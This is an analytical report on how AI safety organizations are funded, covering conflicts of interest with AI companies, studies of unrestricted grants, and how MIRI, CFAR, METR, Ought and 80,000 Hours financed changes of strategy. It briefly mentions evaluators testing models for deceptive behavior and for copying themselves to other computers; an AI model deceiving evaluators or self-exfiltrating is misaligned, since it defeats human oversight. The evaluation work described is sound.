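A group that tests or criticizes AI companies has reason to worry about taking their money. If Anthropic's staff and shareholders provide most of such a group's funding, it may hesitate to publish a report that hurts Anthropic. Several organizations have adopted policies to prevent this.

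METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to models and computing credits. The AI Now Institute, a policy group that often criticizes the industry, refuses corporate donations. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes grades for AI companies' safety practices, has said it accepts no money from large technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

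These policies stop a company from canceling a grant after a bad report, but not from controlling access. A company decides which outsiders see an unreleased model, for how long, and often what they may publish about it. An evaluator that embarrasses the company might not get access to the next model, much as a grantee might not get a renewal. Companies don't always use this power to hide bad news, but disclosure can depend on their choice. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic chose to publish the advice.

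Company money can cast doubt on a result without changing it, as Epoch AI found. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and got access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch didn't disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted it should have negotiated harder for openness. There was no good evidence that Epoch had skewed the test in OpenAI's favor, but readers had to decide whether to trust a score from a benchmark the company had commissioned.

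It is much harder to avoid money from a company's shareholders than from the company itself. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the grantmakers associated with these four gave about $475 million of the $541 million that the larger private funders put into AI safety in 2025. Some of that came from other donors, and some of the investors may have sold shares since. But a group that refused money from anyone who had backed Anthropic would have gone without most of the field's private funding, and that was before the far larger fortunes from Anthropic's stock market listing arrived.

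MIRI wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, which would be disastrous for Anthropic's share price. Yet the fund that Tallinn finances recommended general support for MIRI in 2025, and Moskovitz gave to it in 2026. This is good evidence that at least two Anthropic shareholders will fund views that could cost them a great deal. It's weaker evidence about everyone else, because MIRI was well known for its opinions long before these gifts and had savings to fall back on. A new group with three months of runway and one donor on Anthropic's staff might write a milder report without anyone asking it to, and readers couldn't learn that from any funding policy.

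An evaluator can at least make this influence easier to see. Each report could state who paid for the work, who supplied the model, whether the company that made the model could delay or veto publication, and whether any of the evaluator's staff own shares in that company. With that information, the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems could have decided whether they wanted to work for OpenAI.

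## Do organizations with unrestricted money change direction more easily?

Lifting the restrictions on grants may change little if funders can steer their grantees through the hope of renewal. Even so, unrestricted gifts rose from 30% to 42% of US foundation grants to nonprofits between 2016 and 2022, according to *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Jennifer Walsh, 2025).

Most studies of how organizations use unrestricted money looked at budgets, but an organization can change its plan completely while its budget stays the same. Charities seem to have used unrestricted money mainly to do more of what they already did. The evidence is stronger that it helps scientists try something new, though changing fields has serious drawbacks for them.

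### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott gave more than $19 billion in unrestricted gifts to over 2,000 organizations in five years. Recipients could spend the money on anything, at any time. Her team chose most of them through private research, so many leaders first heard about the money by phone. The typical gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that does research for donors, studied the recipients for three years. For the final report, *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed the leaders of 1,894 organizations, and 813 responded. Of those who described their programs, 61% had spent or would spend some of the money on new programs, 45% on innovation or risk-taking, and 36% on strategic planning. About half of all respondents said the gift let them take risks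 they wouldn't have considered before.

These answers mostly describe additions rather than changes of strategy. Leaders chose from a list of 14 ways to spend money on programs, and closing a program wasn't on it. A food bank that added cooking classes and a clinic that replaced medical care with lobbying would both have ticked "new programmatic initiatives".

The survey also has some evidence on whether unrestricted money made organizations less dependent on other funders. Since the gift, 29% had looked for funding that better fitted their values and strategy, and 10% had turned down a grant that didn't fit. Only 4% had turned one down because it was restricted, even with a $5 million gift.

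There are good reasons to discount the survey's positive responses. People who have just received millions of dollars, and may hope for more, are unlikely to complain. The center also received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. The center checked whether an organization's size or location affected its chance of responding, but couldn't check whether organizations that had struggled with the gift were less likely to respond.

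The gifts were also enormous compared with the roughly $123,000 that larger foundations typically give at a time, so it's hard to tell whether recipients started new programs because the money was unrestricted or because there was so much of it. A restricted gift of $5 million for a new program would have produced a new program too.

### What the recipients spent

Using tax filings, which recipients' gratitude doesn't affect, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that recipients' expenses grew by nearly 50% in the two years after Scott's gift, compared with about 25% at similar nonprofits. But they matched the two groups on budget, field and sources of income, not on earlier growth. Scott's recipients had been growing faster than most charities before she chose them, which could explain part of the gap.

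Walsh dealt with this better. She matched each of 567 recipients to four other nonprofits with similar expenses, donations, grantmaking and staff numbers over the four years before the gift, and compared how the two groups changed afterward. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the gifts the recipients would have kept growing at the same pace as their matches. The two groups did move together in the years before the gifts.

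Within two years, the average recipient had raised extra donations worth 64% of the gift and spent the equivalent of 106% of it: 32% on staff pay, 26% on grants to other organizations and individuals, and 47% on all other costs. Apart from the grants, recipients divided the new money much as they had divided the old. Charities that mainly provided services had spent about 2% of their budgets on grants, and raised that share by 2.5 percentage points. Walsh takes this as a sign that they were running out of good ways to expand their own work.

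Walsh also tested a common argument for unrestricted money, called the nonprofit starvation cycle. The argument is that donors who pay only for projects leave charities unable to spend enough on management or build up savings. If so, unrestricted money should have increased management spending and savings, especially at charities that had relied on restricted grants. She found no reliable increase in either, even at those charities.

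Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that recipients held twice as many months of reserves as similar charities two years after the gift. The two studies define savings differently. Walsh's estimate for liquid savings also suggests larger reserves, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive. Whether charities save the money matters because they can use savings to change direction later. By mid-2024, organizations that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent only 60% of them.

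Tax data can easily miss a change of strategy. If the fictional laboratory moved five researchers from interpretability to policy at the same salaries, the categories Walsh studied would barely change. Averages can also hide changes. If one recipient in 20 had abandoned its old plan, the average for all 567 would hardly have changed.

Walsh's results are more informative about what donors give up. Two years after the gift, pay had risen by 9% for the highest-paid employee, 13.6% for the next four and 5.8% for other staff. She estimates that if those raises are permanent, the top five will receive 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and the extra donations. This fits the concern that leads some funders to restrict grants, that managers will put their own interests first, although the leaders were also running larger organizations, which may explain some of the raises. A doctoral dissertation,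 *Unrestricted Cash Windfalls and Nonprofit Operating Outcomes* (2023), found that executives' raises came some time after windfalls, and suggested that boards were rewarding them for managing more charitable work.

### Capacity and efficiency

In *Unrestricted funding and nonprofit capacities*, Wiepking and de Wit (2024) draw on earlier research and interviews with 20 organizations funded by two Dutch charity lotteries to set out what unrestricted money ought to do for a nonprofit. A summary for funders, *Benefits and downsides of unrestricted funding to non-profit organisations* (2023), lists seven abilities that such money may improve: managing finances, running operations, keeping staff, adapting, planning, staying on mission and innovating.

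Unrestricted money helps an organization respond quickly to an emergency, but it also helps it stick to a long-term plan that other funders won't support. Wiepking and de Wit also warn that organizations may become less critical of their own work if they don't have to report on its impact. This would be a serious problem for a research group, because a group that stops checking whether its plan works has no reason to change it. Their model is a set of reasonable hypotheses, and 20 interviews with grateful grantees can't show how large any of these effects are.

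Other researchers ask whether unrestricted money makes nonprofits more efficient. *Exploring the Dynamics* (2026), a paper in Nonprofit and Voluntary Sector Quarterly, starts from the concern that restricted money may cause inefficiency. But a study by Hung and Berrett, reported in The NonProfit Times, linked restricted donations to higher program output, mostly because of permanently restricted gifts. They thought the size of those gifts might explain the link. Similarly, Yermack found that art museums with more restricted capital spent more on programs.

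Efficiency is a poor guide to whether an organization follows new evidence. The laboratory could keep producing interpretability papers more cheaply every year after its leaders had stopped believing in them. If it then moved into policy, it would probably look less efficient for a year or two while its staff learned the new work.

### Scientists with free money

The best evidence that unrestricted money changes what people work on comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, with scientists who relied on the US National Institutes of Health.

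The Howard Hughes Medical Institute says that it funds "people, not projects". Its investigators get five years of money, usually renewed at least once, and can drop a line of work that isn't going anywhere. Investigators found the first review fairly forgiving. If the institute ends its support, it pays for another two years so that the scientist can find other money without closing the laboratory. An NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a project whose experiments the scientist has already planned. The reviewers who decide on its renewal are much harder on failure.

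Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the investigators. Relative to the prizewinners, Howard Hughes funding was associated with:

- 39% more papers
- 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%
- 35% more "flops", meaning papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment

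The researchers also looked at how the keywords on each scientist's papers changed, which is close to a direct measure of changing direction. After their appointment, the investigators' keywords changed more than the prizewinners' did and were more novel, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

The keywords are more convincing evidence than the flops. Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that investigators were taking more risks, but the investigators also published 39% more papers, so the share that flopped hardly changed.

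It is also unclear how much of the difference came from freedom, because Howard Hughes investigators also had longer funding, better feedback, more prestige and often more money. The study drew on Gustavo Manso's theory that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. An unrestricted grant that comes up for renewal in 12 months offers freedom but little tolerance for failure.

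Restricted money doesn't always prevent a change of direction either. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers funded the application but urged him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended if the project had failed, and we hear much less about scientists who took similar risks and failed.

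### The cost of changing fields

Even when a funder allows a change, researchers may not want to make it. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, compared the topics of targeted NIH calls for proposals with scientists' earlier work to estimate how much money it took to get them to change topic. Even a small change took a large amount of expected funding. Targeted calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. These findings give funders some reason to steer researchers, but also reason to expect them to stay where they are unless they are paid to move.

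Work also tends to be less well received when researchers change fields. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers moved by comparing the journals they cited in a new paper with those they had cited before. Across millions of papers, about 7% of those closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5%, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

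Researchers may move when their work is already going badly, in which case the move didn't cause the poor results. Hill and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying events that researchers didn't choose. Some researchers had relied on a paper that a journal later retracted, and many others turned to COVID-19 in 2020. In both cases, larger moves still went with larger penalties.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper had underexplored the benefits of changing direction, and questioned its use of journals to stand in for fields. Citations are an especially poor measure of a move into policy, because a good briefing for a senator may never be cited. The penalty also compares people who moved with people who didn't, but an organization whose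 plan is failing needs to compare a clumsy start on a new plan with continuing the old one.

Freedom to change is worth much less to an organization that would be bad at the new work, as the earlier worked example shows. Suppose the staff's inexperience halves the value of plan B, whether or not the evidence turns against plan A. Forbidding any change still yields 7.6, while letting the grantee change plans freely now yields 7.8 − 5.4b, where b is again the chance that it wrongly abandons a good plan. Freedom is now the better choice only if b is below about 0.04, compared with 0.42 before.

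An organization can avoid some retraining by hiring people who already know the new field. MIRI raised its outreach spending while it cut research, so it didn't have to retrain all its mathematicians as lobbyists. Hiring new people takes money that isn't already committed to existing staff.

AI tools might also make it easier to enter a new field, though the early evidence isn't encouraging. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a 2026 study in which James Evans and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers and found that AI tools favored established fields over new ideas. Those papers predate the strongest current models, so the pattern could change quickly.

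### Which studies measure a change of direction

| Study | Evidence | Measures a change of direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Smith Arrillaga and colleagues | Leaders' answers and tax filings | Only new programs and risks that leaders reported |
| Walsh | Tax filings | Only shifts between types of spending |
| *Unrestricted Cash Windfalls and Nonprofit Operating Outcomes* | Tax filings | No, finances and pay |
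| Wiepking and de Wit | Interviews and earlier research | No, it proposes possible effects |
| *Exploring the Dynamics* | Nonprofits' resources and efficiency | No |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Scientists' papers | Yes, through keywords |
| Myers | Responses to NIH calls for proposals | Yes, for individual scientists |
| Hill and colleagues | Papers and patents | Yes, but it studies results more than funding terms |

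Only the Howard Hughes study both compares people with more and less restricted funding and measures whether their work changed direction. None of the nonprofit studies counts how many organizations switched from one main kind of work to another.

### Why funders' choices distort the evidence

Funders usually give unrestricted money to organizations they already trust. Scott's team looked for stable finances, a record of several years, evidence of results and experienced leaders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses from scientists whom research institutions have nominated. If these grantees later adapt well, they might have done so with restricted money too.

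Suppose there are 100 well-run organizations and 100 badly run ones. Over a few years, 30% of the well-run organizations and 10% of the badly run ones change strategy because of new evidence, whatever kind of money they have. Funders give unrestricted grants to 80 of the well-run organizations and 20 of the badly run ones, and restricted grants to the rest. Among the 100 with unrestricted money, 26 change strategy, compared with 14 of the 100 with restricted money. The kind of money has no effect in this example, but organizations with unrestricted money change strategy nearly twice as often because more of them are well run.

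The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A charity with stable finances and a long record of success has less reason than most to change its plan, so Scott's recipients may have been unusually likely to keep theirs. Matching charities on their budgets doesn't remove either bias, because tax filings don't show how good the leaders' judgment is or whether their plan is still working. Walsh names Scott's selection of recipients as the main limitation of her study.

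### A better test

A funder could solve this by choosing grantees as usual and then drawing lots to decide the terms. Suppose it picks 200 research organizations and gives each $500,000 over two years. Half get general support, and the other half must spend the money on the work in their proposals unless the funder approves a change. Because the terms are assigned at random and every organization gets the same sum for the same period, any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the restriction.

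The funder would also need to measure changes in strategy. Before the lots are drawn, each organization could write down its main plan and what evidence would make it drop that plan. Two years later, readers who didn't know which terms an organization had received could compare its work with that document, recording whether the plan changed and whether the evidence justified the change. Counting changes alone would give high scores to organizations that switch plans without good reason.

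If 10% of organizations with restricted grants and 25% of those with unrestricted grants changed their plans, a trial with 200 organizations would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with all 89 recipients of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round would have slightly less than a 50% chance. To enroll enough organizations, several AI safety funders would have to run the trial together or include research groups from other fields.

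The grants would cost $100 million, but the funder would have made them anyway. The experiment itself would take up readers' time and give half the grantees some worse terms. Some science funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already draw lots between proposals they rate about equally, so the idea has some precedent.

A cheaper study could use existing records. Charities report on Form 990 whether they started any significant new program that year, and whether they stopped or significantly changed an existing one. Researchers could compare the answers of Scott's recipients with those of Walsh's matched charities. Some charities probably fill in these boxes carelessly, and small groups hosted by a larger charity don't file their own form, but the comparison would at least measure changes of direction.

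### Small AI safety groups

We can learn little about AI safety organizations from the results for service charities. More than half of the organizations in the Scott survey provide services directly, and only 8% do research. A food bank is unlikely to discover that people no longer need food, so it should usually spend extra money on more of the same work. Walsh found that charities stuck to their previous activities, but that may be because most of them had good plans.

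The typical organization in the survey also had 50 staff, so it could start a new program alongside the old ones. A group of six alignment researchers that wants to start policy work has to stop doing something else, which makes the change harder for its staff and more visible to its donors. An advantage of being small is that the group's leaders can talk to everyone affected in an afternoon.

Biomedical research is a closer match, particularly for changes within technical work. A group moving from interpretability to testing models for deception is in roughly the same position as a Howard Hughes investigator who drops one line of experiments for another. It keeps most of its skills, and the main risk is that the new work produces nothing for a year or two. I expect flexible money to help such a group if it lasts through that period.

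A move from research into policy is a much bigger change than most that the biomedical studies measured. Howard Hughes investigators remained biologists, at the same universities and usually in the same laboratories. A small AI safety group that turns to policy may need new staff, new contacts and a different reputation, and it probably has no university to support it if it fails. Unrestricted money makes that move possible, but a group with enough for six months could easily spend it all before finding out whether it was good at the new work.

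## How have existential risk organizations paid for changes of strategy?

When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, it had reserves for roughly three years of spending, which gave it plenty of time to find out whether it was good at the new work. Most of that money came from supporters of its technical research, who gave it before the new plan existed. MIRI has published enough for outsiders to trace its plans and finances over more than a decade. Other existential risk organizations have published less. Several changed course by quite different means, and one closed.

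### MIRI sells its conference, 2012–2013

Until 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, did research, taught courses in clear thinking and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI (2013) announced that it would now do only research, mainly on mathematical problems in AI alignment. It expected little from further outreach, partly because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new center at Cambridge could do outreach with the prestige of their universities. The courses moved to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and a company called Singularity University bought the conference.

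MIRI funded part of its new work by selling old work. In its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), the director told supporters that most of the sale money would go into a special fund for alignment researchers and wouldn't cover daily operations. To fund operations, MIRI was running a matching drive that had raised $93,000 of its $115,000 target. It therefore still needed its small donors to like the new plan, or at least to keep giving.

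MIRI also tested the plan cheaply before hiring anyone for it. A four-person workshop in November 2012 had produced a surprisingly good result in logic, and MIRI planned more workshops of four to eight people at about $5,000 each. Twenty would have cost $100,000, perhaps a year's pay and expenses for one researcher.

### Open Philanthropy's general support, 2016–2020

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors had given $631,957 in that summer's fundraiser, MIRI's biggest until then. In 2016 it gained a much larger supporter, Open Philanthropy, which doubted its main work. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers, with help from eight outside academics, reviewed five of MIRI's best recent results. They judged that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda was less promising than others they might fund. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed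 output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student.

Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI anyway because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when few others were working on it. It would have given about $1.5 million a year if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible.

Open Philanthropy also said publicly that, before renewing its support for MIRI in two years, it would probably need to see a clearer case for the existing research, impressive results from a newer agenda closer to mainstream machine learning, or some other new benefit. Its advisers thought the existing research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. They also suspected that safety research worked best in close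 contact with machine learning research. MIRI therefore knew that its new funder leaned toward work closer to mainstream machine learning.

MIRI changed its research strategy and continued to receive funding. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had changed its mind mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed a result from MIRI's old agenda very positively. In the same year MIRI began a new set of research directions. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, was most excited by an attempt to find foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on the training methods of modern machine learning.

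The grant was for general support, so MIRI didn't need permission for any of this. Two more general support grants followed, the first for $2.65 million and the second for $7.7 million. A committee set the size of each by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) and its page for the 2020 grant.

This is decent evidence that a funder can pay half of an organization's budget without choosing its plan. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how much Open Philanthropy had learned about the new research, most of which MIRI kept secret by default.

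The money changed MIRI's size more than its direction. MIRI (2017) expected its budget to grow from about $1.9 million that year to $3.5 million in 2019, and in 2020 it spent more than $7.4 million. MIRI had previously set its fundraising targets to give it a year's runway, but in 2017 it raised this to 18 months because it was larger. By 2024 it wanted at least two years.

MIRI also came to depend more on Open Philanthropy. When the largest grant arrived, MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would supply $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. Of the new grant, $1.46 million was to come from a partnership between Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI received the same amount. If Delo had promised the money to MIRI directly,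 MIRI would have had to find a replacement itself.

### "Largely failed," December 2020

Eight months after announcing that grant, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 wasn't working. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for something new. MIRI had no replacement plan and was considering whether to house several approaches to alignment or to explore for a while and then commit to a single new one.

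It had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and could expect another $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021. It therefore skipped its usual winter fundraiser and told donors it would make its case when its plans were firmer.

A year earlier, in December 2019, MIRI described the same research as making "steady progress" while raising money, though it admitted the concrete results were disappointing. Another year of poor results could easily explain the change of tone. But MIRI also had enough money to be blunt. An organization that had to raise its next year's salaries in December 2020 would have been tempted to choose gentler words than "largely failed", and its staff might have taken longer to admit the failure to themselves.

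### Nearly $20 million for an organization without a plan

In the spring of 2021, while MIRI was still looking for a new plan, it received its two largest gifts from individuals up to then. The anonymous investor gave $15.6 million, which MIRI had to spend over several years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. Both donors had given before. Together the gifts would pay for about three years at the rate MIRI then expected to spend.

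This was probably not just a reward for candor. Cryptocurrency prices were very high that spring, and MIRI has since written that donors with cryptocurrency fortunes tend to support it in boom years. The donors may have trusted its leaders to find another plan, but they may also just have had a lot of money to give away.

The gifts paid for MIRI's search for a new strategy. In 2021 and 2022 it supported smaller research projects, published its leaders' increasingly bleak views and debated strategy with other researchers. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest in several years. In 2023 it settled on policy and communications. In the update announcing this, MIRI wrote that it should "just ditch" any of its old beliefs or strategies that turned out to be wrong and move on.

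MIRI could change its strategy without asking anyone only because of the two gifts it received in 2021. At the end of 2023 it held about $19.4 million, including money it couldn't spend yet, which was slightly less than the gifts combined. Without them, MIRI would have run out of money at about the time it announced its new strategy if it had spent at the same rate. In practice it would have cut its staff or gone to donors much earlier, probably with a half-formed plan and no results to support it.

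### Testing the new strategy on donors

MIRI held its first formal fundraiser for the new strategy in December 2025. It had planned one for a year earlier but postponed it because it still had $16 million in reserve (MIRI, 2024). It spent more than $12 million across 2024 and 2025, so it had put a lot of money into the new strategy before most donors had a real chance to decide whether to fund it.

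Because MIRI waited to hold a fundraiser, it had work to show donors. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the race to build superintelligent AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced them. A fundraiser in late 2023 would have depended on whether donors believed MIRI could do such work.

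By December 2025, MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve. It forecast spending of about $8 million in 2026, so it was $6 million short of the two years of reserves it wanted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million of donations, although the fund's announcement lists only $1.39 million of its support as a matching pledge. MIRI hoped other donors would give $4.4 million.

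Donors gave $1,802,437. With the match, the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, which was 57% of the goal and the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors had given $514,853 by the end of December 24, so MIRI could still have lost more than $1 million of the match. They gave nearly $1.3 million in the last week. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, and the total rose later as MIRI added mailed checks, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor advised funds.

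MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its fundraising goal. But in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete it, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. By April MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves.

The fundraiser and the two later gifts totaled $16.3 million. Moskovitz gave 61% of it, almost exactly the share of MIRI's budget that Open Philanthropy had covered in 2020 and 2021. The roughly 350 people who donated in December gave 11%. The two large gifts extended MIRI's runway, at its forecast rate of spending, from about 20 months to more than three years. Without them, MIRI would have had to decide how many of its planned hires it could afford.

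### Did the old funders follow?

MIRI estimated that 155 of its December donors had given before and 195 were new. The returning donors gave 62% of the money. The table lists what is known about each source of money before 2023 and what it gave after the change of strategy.

| Donor | Before the turn to policy | In the 2025 fundraiser or early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Most of the $14.6M that Open Philanthropy recommended from 2016 to 2020 | $10M |
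| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 in 2020 | $1.6M match |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $1.01M in 2017 and $15.6M in 2021 | Unknown |
| Vitalik Buterin | More than $1M, then $4.38M in 2021 | Not among the donors MIRI named |
| Anonymous donor of January 2026 | Unknown | $2.9M |
| 155 returning donors | Unknown | About $1.12M |
| 195 new donors | None | About $0.68M |

At least two of the large funders stayed with MIRI. The anonymous donor of 2026 could be the investor of 2021 or someone new to MIRI. Buterin's absence from a partial list is weak evidence about his support, especially since cryptocurrency prices had been falling for much of the previous three months.

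Moskovitz's gift is the most informative. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* describes his foundation, Good Ventures, as having no staff of its own and working closely with Coefficient Giving. MIRI credited the $10 million to Moskovitz by name, without mentioning either organization or giving his reasons. He had written in 2024 that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community around LessWrong, where MIRI has deep roots. This is weak evidence that he gave to support the policy work rather than out of old loyalty.

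It's harder to judge how the small donors responded, because MIRI published how many of its donors were returning but not how many earlier donors gave nothing. The 155 returning donors would be about half of its earlier supporters if 300 people had given in its last few years of fundraising, but fewer than one in six if 1,000 had. Some people would also have stopped giving to any organization in the six years since the previous fundraiser.

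MIRI's 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors. The 2025 appeal attracted about 100 more people and three times as much money, so the new strategy clearly didn't leave MIRI without donors. But MIRI's budget had grown faster than its number of small donors. The 2015 summer fundraiser covered 38% of that year's spending, while the December 2025 donations, before the match, covered 25%.

When a reader of MIRI's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, an employee replied that MIRI wanted supporters who would fund a range of odd experiments without a full justification of each, and that donors who wanted a specific product would be right to give less. The employee personally thought the failed research of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing.

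The reader answered that other charities also change their projects often, and still tell donors which ones failed, what they cost and what the results suggest about future projects. This is a reasonable request. If MIRI asks donors to trust its judgment, they need some record of that judgment to decide whether they should. MIRI's approach does protect its freedom to change strategy, since donors who accept these terms are unlikely to object to the next change. It probably also explains why a few very rich supporters matter so much to MIRI.

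### The Center for Applied Rationality, 2016

CFAR, which MIRI had spun off in 2013, also changed its strategy, with much less money behind the change. It had taught reasoning skills in paid workshops to people with all kinds of aims. In December 2016 its leader, Anna Salamon, announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) that CFAR would concentrate on people working on existential risk, and on AI safety above all. She wanted to improve how these people think without pressing CFAR's own opinions on them.

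At least two small donors objected in public. One, a lawyer who worked on homelessness, said he would probably end his modest yearly gift. He thought CFAR's methods would suffer if nearly everyone who tested them cared about the same cause, because staff would be tempted to keep whatever methods led people to that cause. He also pointed out that progress on AI risk is hard to measure, so CFAR would struggle to learn whether its new training worked. He would have accepted AI seminars alongside the general ones. The other donor had already stopped giving and offered to support a neutral replacement more generously than CFAR.

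Some supporters who agreed with Salamon about AI thought AI safety was so important that CFAR should stay neutral, because an open focus on it might put off the varied people CFAR needed to attract. CFAR published a second post nine days later, partly to answer them. One former participant had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose views on AI the participant doubted.

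Much of the old program continued. Salamon told a supporter that the general workshops would get about as much development time as before, with less direct focus. Her reasons were that CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in reasoning and still depended on workshop fees for part of its operating budget. Some of the more exploratory workshops would run only if CFAR could pay for them.

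Those fees were unrestricted, and CFAR could have spent them on AI safety training. But they came in only while people kept buying general workshops, so they tied CFAR to its old work more firmly than many restricted grants would have, since a grant for workshops would have ended on a known date.

CFAR may have lost more support by announcing the change than the change itself required. The workshops that continued could have given the lawyer most of what he wanted, but he objected to the mission. A vaguer announcement might have kept his gift, but he could fairly have complained once he worked out what CFAR was doing. Both objectors described their gifts as modest, so CFAR probably lost little money by being honest.

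The position of CFAR's large funders is less clear. Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its first MIRI grant lists CFAR among its grantees, so at least one large funder worried about AI risk was already supporting CFAR before the announcement. That makes the change easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for it.

### Four other ways to change

The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, did theoretical work on alignment. Christiano had been one of the more optimistic advisers who reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy. A team at the center under Beth Barnes began testing whether new AI models could do dangerous things such as copying themselves to other computers. In September 2023 the center announced that this team would become a separate nonprofit, which took the name METR at the end of the year.

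The center didn't have to persuade its donors to pay for a different kind of work, because the theory group stayed at the center. Donors could support either group or both. The new organization, METR, could attract its own funders. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from large donors for ambitious charitable projects. Separation also let METR set its own policy on money from AI companies. But a new charity needs its own board, accounts and tax exemption, and it starts without savings unless the parent gives it some.

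Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit, turned its new work into a company. It first studied factored cognition, the idea of answering a hard question by splitting it into pieces small enough to check. Open Philanthropy considered this relevant to AI alignment and recommended $1,593,333 in general support (*Ought — General Support (2020)*). Ought then built Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers find and summarize scientific papers. In September 2023, Elicit became a public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors.

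Once it was a company, Elicit had to persuade investors that researchers would pay for its tool for reading papers, rather than persuade grantmakers that the tool made AI safer. Subscriptions may tie a company to its product more closely than workshop fees tied CFAR to its workshops, and investors also expect growth. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant predates the company by three years, so it isn't evidence of whether the funder welcomed the move. A charity that hands its technology to a company also has to receive fair value for it, since the technology is held for the charity's purposes.

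In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, because it thought AGI might arrive within a few years. It had long advised people on how to do good with their careers across many causes, from global health to preventing pandemics, though it ranked AI risk at or near the top. It kept its older articles online but planned to write far less new material on other problems.

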